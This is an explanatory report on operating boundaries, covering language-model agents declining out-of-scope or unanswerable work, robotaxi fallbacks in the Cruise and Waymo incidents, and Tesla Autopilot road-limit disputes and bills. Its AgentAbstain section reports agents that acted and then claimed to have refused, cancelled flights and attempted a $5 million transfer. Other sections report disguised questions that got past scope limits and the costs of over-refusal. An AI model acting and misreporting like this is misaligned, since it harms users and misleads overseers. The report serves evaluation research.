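Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting tests, individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. By early December the agency had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation, and Tesla's answers were still not public.

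## Testing whether language models decline work outside their scope

A developer can also write the envelope into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user message. For the invoice agent, the developer might list the six conditions and instruct the agent to hand everything else to a clerk. The model is then the boundary detector, and if it wrongly judges that an invoice meets the conditions, nothing else stops the agent from processing it.

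A model may need to decline a request because it falls outside the model's assigned job, because information is missing, or because the model is likely to get the answer wrong. A model that reliably declines for one of these reasons may not do so for the others. For example, a personnel assistant that correctly answers a chemistry question has still worked outside its scope.

### Off-topic questions, plain and disguised

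Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether models stick to an assigned job. They turned each model into 21 different agents, including a banking assistant and a medical scheduler. Each agent's system prompt set out its role, what it could and could not do, and a standard reply to out-of-scope requests. The agents then faced three sets of questions:

- 50 in-domain questions per agent, which three people had all judged to be in scope;
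- 3,351 plain off-topic questions from exams in subjects such as astronomy and law;
- the same off-topic questions after another language model had rewritten them to look like part of the agent's job.

The off-topic questions measure the detector's catch rate, and the in-domain ones its false refusal rate. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed ones. These are some of the results in English:

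| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 open models (two from each of six families) | 88% | 70% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |

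Most open models recognised their own job but accepted most of the disguised questions. The same pattern appeared in Chinese and Hindi. The best closed models did far better, but another disguise got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their job. A high refusal rate therefore applies only to the kinds of disguise tested.

Refusal also depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. In another experiment with a personnel assistant, the researchers began with a disguised off-topic question that the model was known to answer, then asked other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% on plain questions and from 69% to 3% on disguised ones.

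The wording of the system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first paragraph of the system prompt, 85% when given six paragraphs, and 71% when given all eight. An assessor should therefore test the exact prompt customers will use and repeat the test whenever the developer edits it.

The off-topic questions were also very different from the agents' jobs. It is easier to tell astronomy exam questions from banking than to tell an invoice for €5,010 from one for €4,990. Good results on this test are therefore little evidence of how the agents would handle cases close to the boundary.

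### Two reminders that raise refusal rates

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short instructions after each user's message. In P-ground, they told the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before responding. In Q-ground, they told it to rewrite the question in its shortest form and then respond, which removes some of the disguise.

The P-ground reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and lowered its acceptance of in-domain questions by about one percentage point. The Q-ground reminder raised refusal to 37% and lowered acceptance by eight points. For GPT-5, both reminders raised refusal of disguised questions from 63% to about 74%, with almost no loss of acceptance.

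With P-ground, other models accepted far fewer in-domain questions. Gemma-3 (27B) fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 57%. Either reminder is easy to try, but a developer has to measure both rates again afterwards.

### Questions with no good answer

A request can be within an agent's job and still be impossible to answer properly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, as when someone asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear or concern events after the model's training. Three of the datasets are maths and science tests from which the researchers removed the background information.

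A second language model classifies each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the researchers also checked how often abstentions were appropriate and found they generally were.

Results for the 20 models ranged from near-perfect on one dataset to near zero on a medical one, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Surprisingly, abstention was on average 24% lower in two reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, than in the ordinary models from which they had been trained. It was lower even in maths and science, which reasoning training emphasises. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and sometimes their working included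 doubts that the final answer left out.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain, and detecting a boundary does not help if the model answers anyway.

Reasoning does not always make models refuse less. Lei and colleagues tested seven Qwen-3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, five refused fewer plain off-topic questions, but the other two refused more, and one of those two went from refusing 24% of disguised questions to refusing 93%. The training may matter more than the reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such a reward helps, and *EARS* (2026) describes another method, Abstain-R1, which rewards a model for abstaining and asking a useful follow-up question.

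### Scoring rules that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may select models that guess.

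The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, then:

> Expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty of 3 as 2.) The formula is a version of Chow's rule, and the invoice customer's 94% threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 16.

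The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. With 1 point for each correct answer and a 3-point penalty for each wrong one, the same responses would average −2.10 points for o4-mini and −0.46 for GPT-5-mini, both below the 0 points a model would get for declining every question.

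The researchers then told four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how they would score the answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero.

It helped to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, under ordinary instructions, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected this safeguard.

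Confidence targets deal only with wrong answers, so they would not stop the personnel assistant from correctly answering a chemistry question. To test scope, the scoring would also have to penalise *correct* answers to out-of-scope questions.

### Stopping partway and checking the evidence

A reasoning model can abstain partway through its work. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attach a small extra network that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. At each step, the network estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, which represents the value of handing the problem to someone else, the model stops.

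They proved that, with accurate estimates, this method does at least as well as deciding from the question alone or never abstaining. Waiting until a fixed later point to decide can still be better if work that looks unpromising often recovers.

On a set of olympiad maths problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When it used one method to abstain on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. But it then gave only about 6 right answers per 100 problems, down from 16. The method also saves computing time. So far the evidence comes from small models, mostly on maths.

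In science, weak evidence is often the reason for abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a system that splits a claim into conditions and uses another model to check each one against published text. The system rejects the claim if the text contradicts any critical condition and supports it only if the text supports them all. In tests with six language models, accuracy differed only modestly between models, but abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced errors.

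The confidence score comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence, so when the system answers questions, one well-supported condition can produce a confident "yes" even if another has no evidence. For an invoice, where every condition must hold, the developer should instead base the score on the condition with the weakest evidence.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that declines too readily has low coverage, and a combined score can hide this. Lei and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of their acceptance rate and average refusal rate, a kind of average that falls sharply if either rate is low. Mistral (24B) scores 80 and Qwen-3 (235B) scores 78, so they look almost equally good.

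Suppose a bank's assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, and 500 of them are off-topic but disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral would answer about 118 of the 500 and Qwen-3 about 357. But Mistral would refuse about 2,550 of the 9,500 legitimate questions, compared with 90 for Qwen-3. That is roughly ten extra legitimate questions refused for each extra off-topic question stopped. This might be worthwhile if answering an off-topic question could lead to a transfer of money, but not if the worst result is help with astronomy homework.

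The same trade-off appears when developers combine several models. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, another 2026 paper, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions that involve images, both alone and in a system of several agents in sequence. Alone, it answered 66% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 53% of the unanswerable ones. In the multi-agent system, abstention rose to 91% but correct answers fell to 46%.

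Asking a clarifying question may cost less than refusing, so the developer should count the two separately.

### Agents that act before they decline

Most of these tests score a single answer, but an agent takes a series of actions and may discover the reason to stop only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents with simulated tools, on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

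The two best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 91% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65% of those it should have declined. Opus acted correctly on 77% of the first group and declined 79% of the second.

These results suggest that progress up to spring 2026 was uneven. Newer Claude models declined out-of-scope work more reliably than older ones, by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at declining. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. *EARS* warns that artificially altered requests may not resemble real ones.

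The agents' actions revealed failures that were not apparent from their final messages. In 2.6% of the tasks they should have declined, agents took the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged partway through, agents had already seen it in 74% of the failures.

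Each task contained only one reason to stop, but an agent that works for days may meet many. If it handles each correctly 95% of the time, and the cases are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting all of the first 20 right. Assuming independence may be too generous, since one mistake in the personnel assistant's conversation made others more likely.

The developer of the invoice agent can use the paired method. For each of the six conditions, it changes one field in a routine invoice so that, for example, the total is €5,010 instead of €4,990 or the bank account no longer matches. It places the altered invoices at random points in long batches and reviews the payment records as well as the agent's messages. If the agent pays even a few of them, the developer has good reason to move those checks from the prompt into ordinary software.

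## What the system does when it reaches the boundary

After a detector correctly finds that a case lies outside the envelope, the system still has to respond. A classifier can decline to label a photograph without changing anything else. But for a car traveling at 65 mph, or an agent that has made only one of two linked payments, stopping is itself an action and carries risks.

### What drivers and cars are supposed to do

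In J3016, a Level 3 system that reaches its limits issues a request to intervene, and the driver has to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" without a driver.

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum that a stop must meet. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system and not Level 4.

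The most detailed public rules on handovers are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a central barrier and ban pedestrians and cyclists. It calls the request to intervene a "transition demand":

- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car would stop before the exit if the driver did nothing.
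- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.
- The system keeps driving in the meantime, and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds.
- If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a standstill, but it may not begin this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the demand started. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².
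- After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. The whole process takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres. At 60 km/h it takes 14 seconds and 200 metres.

A map can show an exit 520 metres ahead, but a cloudburst may come without warning. A car that detects heavy rain only on entering it could drive outside its envelope for up to 19 seconds. If the developer claims safety in rain of up to 10 mm/h, it should either set the car to issue the demand at a lower rate, such as 7 mm/h, or show that the car can cope with heavier rain for those 19 seconds.

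The system must also check that somebody is ready to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, it must issue a transition demand. Any film playing on the car's own screens must stop when the demand begins. These rules make driver readiness measurable, but they don't prove that 10 seconds is long enough for someone who was watching the film. An assessor should ask for tests with distracted drivers.

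The car should stop where the risk is lowest. If it can't change lanes safely, the safest place may be its current lane, so a car that follows the rules could stop on a motorway. It must then stay there until a person moves it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Koopman used two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what followed:

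| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car stopped the second time because its software detected a wheel slipping. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, and without the slip the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

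According to Cruise's recall filing to NHTSA, the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on factors such as the place of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. In this case it wrongly registered a side impact. The car's own body had partly blocked its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian, and the software had lost track of her. The choice of fallback therefore relied on the same perception that had just failed, much as Tesla's visibility detector relies on the cameras it is meant to check.

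The software could not recognise when its normal fallback was dangerous. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a test that looked only for malfunctions would probably have missed this problem.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The department suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not disclosed the pullover when they met the day after the crash. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that without a software fix, its cars might have had another such crash, with someone at risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers have fatal crashes at a rate in the same range, so a developer that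 compares its cars with people can't leave out a fault this frequent.

Koopman suggests that the design reflects Cruise's incentive to clear the road quickly, since critics had attacked robotaxi companies over stranded cars that blocked traffic. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it is in the way.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars wait for remote staff in some situations, which caused a problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

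In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said the requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing in March. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so it overstates the number at dark signals.

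*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the cars' effects during the power cut. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says that its records miss many incidents and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

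Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Refusing new passengers did not clear the cars already on the streets.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waiting for confirmation was cautious for one car at one junction, but it became a hazard when many cars did it together. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others.

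None of these delays would count as a crash, so Waymo's low crash rates can be accurate and still leave out the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped car.

### Planning for many exits at once

Suppose a company runs 800 cars and each needs remote help 1% of the time. On average, eight cars need help at any moment. If they need it independently of one another, a team of 20 will be overloaded only about 0.01% of the time.

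Now suppose a power cut makes a third of the fleet, or 267 cars, request help at the same time. If each request takes a minute, the last car waits more than 13 minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction. If such an outage lasts six hours and happens once a year, the share of time that cars need help rises only from 1% to 1.02%, so an assessor who sees only the annual average would miss the delays.

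An event that pushes cars outside their operating domain may also cut them off from remote help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks. After an earthquake, remote staff might be unable to reach any of the cars.

The invoice agent has a similar weakness. If a large bank changes its account numbers, hundreds of suppliers may update their details in the same week. Under the fifth condition, every invoice over €1,000 from those suppliers goes to a clerk for 90 days. The clerks' 3% error rate came from a normal workload, and they may make more errors with twice as many invoices.

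Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. The alert should help staff act sooner. But reducing the requests also removes a check, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without it.

The company had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet. It also reports that during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

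### More stranded cars in 2026

After the fireworks on 4 July this year, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that they blocked traffic for hours. An electric car uses power while it waits, so a stop that is safe at first may become unsafe if it lasts for hours.

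Heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still could not get through the water and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Reducing the fleet early is better than waiting for a backlog because fewer cars can get stuck, but the cars still on the road need somewhere safe to go.

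These reports show that events other than a power cut could also strand many cars at once, though not how often such failures happen per mile. Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities by August, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for.

### Including the fallback in the claim

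A claim that covers only driving inside the envelope leaves out harm caused by the exits. Let r be the rate of harm inside the envelope, e the number of exits per million miles, and q the probability that an exit causes harm. Then, roughly:

> Total harm per million miles = r + e · q

Suppose a car causes 0.5 injuries per million miles inside its envelope. It leaves the envelope 1,000 times in that distance, and one exit in 5,000 causes an injury. The exits add 0.2 injuries per million miles, for a total of 0.7.

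A narrower envelope can increase the total. If the developer excludes more conditions and r falls to 0.4, but the car exits 2,000 times, the total rises to 0.8. Starting narrow is therefore safer only if the fallback is safe enough that the extra exits don't cancel the reduction in r.

An assessor can judge a fallback with five questions:

1. How much warning does it give? The developer should report the shortest warnings as well as the average, and compare them with the time that ordinary users need to take over.
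2. What is the safe state, and how long does it stay safe? The developer should list situations in which stopping, pulling over or waiting would be dangerous, and show that the system can recognise them.
3. Who takes over? The developer should name the people responsible and explain how they will help if the network fails. At the March hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.
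4. How many simultaneous exits can it absorb? The developer should test this with a drill, state what happens to the next case after capacity runs out, and repeat the drill as the fleet grows. Waymo would not tell the hearing how many cars it had for each remote operator.
5. Does the developer count and report exits? The figures should include how long each one lasted, where it happened and how it ended.

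Waymo's handling of its stoppage data shows why the last question needs a firm answer. At a regulator's conference on 9 January, the company claimed that the figures for the power cut were confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily published the total, but maintained that the data in its quarterly reports were confidential. San Francisco therefore still can't see where the cars stopped or for how long, information it says it needs to plan for the next emergency.

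## How driving domains have been drawn, enforced and disputed

Tesla and American accident investigators have disagreed since 2016 about whether a carmaker must restrict a driver-assistance system to the roads it was designed for. The dispute began over a limit that Tesla wrote in a manual but did not build into the car. Lawmakers, regulators and a United Nations forum have since produced competing rules about who sets such limits, who may widen them and what happens when a vehicle crosses them.

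### Two crashes with the same pattern

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the Tesla's driver died.

Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. Highway 27A has junctions where vehicles turn across oncoming traffic, but the software let the driver switch on Autopilot there.

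In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver ignore the road for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

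The board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to limit their systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. It also asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify that makers of Level 2 systems, which need constant supervision, had built in such safeguards.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck crossed the highway in front of it at about 11 mph. The driver did not brake or steer away. Again the car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. This time, in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use its partial driving automation as a contributing cause. It also listed NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking that manufacturers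 set such limits.

An enforced road limit would probably have helped in both cases. Autopilot would have been off, so each driver would have had to steer, which is hard to do for long without looking at the road. The result might still have been the same, since people also get distracted when driving by hand.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla rejected the recommendation. It told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment" (quoted in the NTSB's 2021 letter to NHTSA).

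Tesla has a point, because J3016 leaves the driver of a Level 2 car to decide when to switch the system on. Drivers can also see things that no map contains, such as a crowd leaving a stadium. Strictly limiting the system to certain roads would block careful drivers who might use it well elsewhere.

But this argument combines two separate decisions. The driver decides whether to use the system on a particular road at a particular moment, while the manufacturer decides which roads to design it for and knows much better than the driver what it can't handle. At Williston, for example, neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, and few owners would have known to expect that from a car approaching a trailer. Tesla's manual also specified a type of road, which makes little sense if only the driver determines where the system should be used.

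The NTSB replied that J3016 treats the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited. It added that Level 2 systems can already identify the car's location and the type of road, so they can tell whether the road is suitable. Tesla therefore could not argue that enforcement was technically infeasible.

Tesla's position also depends on a driver who is paying attention, and the board had found the opposite in both crashes.

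NHTSA did not take up the board's other recommendation. It replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" of verification and would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The problem at Williston would not have met that test, because Tesla had designed the software to work on roads its manual advised against. The NTSB called the approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur.

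By February 2021 the board had rated the other five carmakers' responses to its recommendation as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable. That October its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk urging Tesla to follow the recommendation, as Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. The board can only make recommendations, so Tesla did not have to comply.

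### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began its own investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It published its conclusions in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was too weak to judge.

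In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish the driver's reaction, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. A condition such as "an attentive driver" is therefore reliable only if the equipment measures attention accurately.

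NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined "a weak driver engagement system" with permissive operation. Each makes the other more dangerous. If a system works almost anywhere, its driver has to watch for almost any hazard, including trucks turning across the road. A weak attention check might do less harm on a motorway, where fewer things can go wrong.

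Other design choices made inattention more likely. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering. Competing systems paused and resumed automatically, so drivers could help steer without turning the feature off. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

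One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. The same kind of crash had happened at Williston seven years earlier.

NHTSA's findings are strong evidence about the design but weaker evidence about road limits, because the agency did not say how many of the 211 crashes were on roads outside the domain Tesla had designed for. Road type is also only one part of an ODD. In another 145 crashes, the car lost traction in slippery conditions, such as on wet roads, and a map-based limit would not have prevented the ones on motorways.

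In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, accepting that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. The defect Tesla described concerned the driver's attention, so the recall did not settle whether Tesla had to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. NHTSA obtained this remedy through its enforcement powers more than seven years after the Williston crash.

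In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Her family's lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways but chose not to stop people using it elsewhere. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The jury also heard arguments about attention monitoring and marketing, so the verdict doesn't show how much weight it gave to the lack of a road restriction.

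### Systems that stay on mapped roads

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads that each company has mapped and approved. The car enforces this limit by comparing its position with a stored map. This is the simplest kind of boundary detector, and a tester can check it by driving off an approved road to see whether hands-free mode ends.

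A system can still be unsafe within such a limit. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB met to consider two fatal crashes involving Ford Mach-Es in hands-free mode. The first car hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio in February 2024. Eight days later, the second hit a stationary Hyundai in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Three people died, according to Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*.

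Both cars were on interstate highways with the hands-free mode running, so they must have been on roads Ford had approved. It is less clear whether they met every other condition. Ford expects drivers to be sober and watching the road, and Homendy said the board would discuss impaired driving, speeding and distraction in connection with the crashes.

The road limit worked in both crashes but could not prevent them, because a map that keeps a car away from junctions does not show that somebody has stopped in the lane ahead. At Level 2 the driver has to notice and respond, and Homendy cited research suggesting that drivers do this badly. In one study, drivers adapted to the car's attention checks and learned when they could ignore the road without setting off a warning. In another, cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than cars without it.

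An assessor should therefore ask the maker of a Level 2 system for proof that the system stays on approved roads and for the rate of harm on those roads when ordinary drivers use it. Federal rules require neither. Homendy complained that American carmakers create their own standards and test themselves against them.

### Three bills in Congress

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. The manufacturer of an ordinary car sold in the United States therefore defines the car's ODD and can widen it with a software update without asking NHTSA. The agency can act later if it finds a safety defect. Three bills would change this in different ways.

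US Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Stay in Your Lane Act* in December 2025. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions, "as defined by the manufacturer", under which a driving system is designed to function safely. Each manufacturer would have to send its definition to NHTSA and publish the same text on its website. It would also have to ensure that the system does not operate outside those conditions, or face civil penalties.

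The bill covers any system that can steer and control speed together for a sustained period, which includes Autopilot and BlueCruise. If it had been law in 2016, and Tesla had declared the limit in its manual, Tesla would have broken the law by letting drivers use Autopilot on Highway 27A. But the bill doesn't require NHTSA to approve a declaration or explicitly allow it to reject one. It also doesn't stop a manufacturer from publishing a wider domain later.

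Representative Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the US House in February. The bill would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, with a complete description of its ODD and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system would have to recognise the limits of its ODD and, when a condition no longer holds, stop safely or, at Level 3, alert the driver. The manufacturer would still define the ODD and could widen it by revising the safety case. NHTSA could demand to see the safety case but would not approve it before the vehicle went on sale. Breaches would carry civil penalties.

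The House bill would require much better evidence than the Senate bill, but it applies only to Levels 3 to 5. It would exempt Autopilot, BlueCruise and Tesla's supervised FSD, although the long dispute about domains has concerned systems of this kind. The bill does not require manufacturers to publish their safety cases, but they would have to report crashes and the mileage figures that outsiders now lack.

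The third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, deals with driverless trucks. A House committee released the text in May, and Cannon (2026) described it in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. The manufacturer would describe the ODD and give the Transportation Secretary evidence that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Congress would set some limits itself by requiring a person on board any automated vehicle that carries children or placarded hazardous materials. The department would also have to cap the number of vehicles assigned to each remote assistant. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how many it assigns.

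Its most unusual provision concerns the boundary of the ODD. While a Level 4 or Level 5 system is driving inside its ODD, the manufacturer takes on the legal duties of a human driver. According to Cannon, the manufacturer keeps those duties if the truck fails to detect that it has left its ODD or fails to reach a safe stop, so the company could not defend itself in those cases by arguing that the truck was outside its ODD.

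Efforts in Congress appear to have stalled for now, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

### When a regulator sets the conditions

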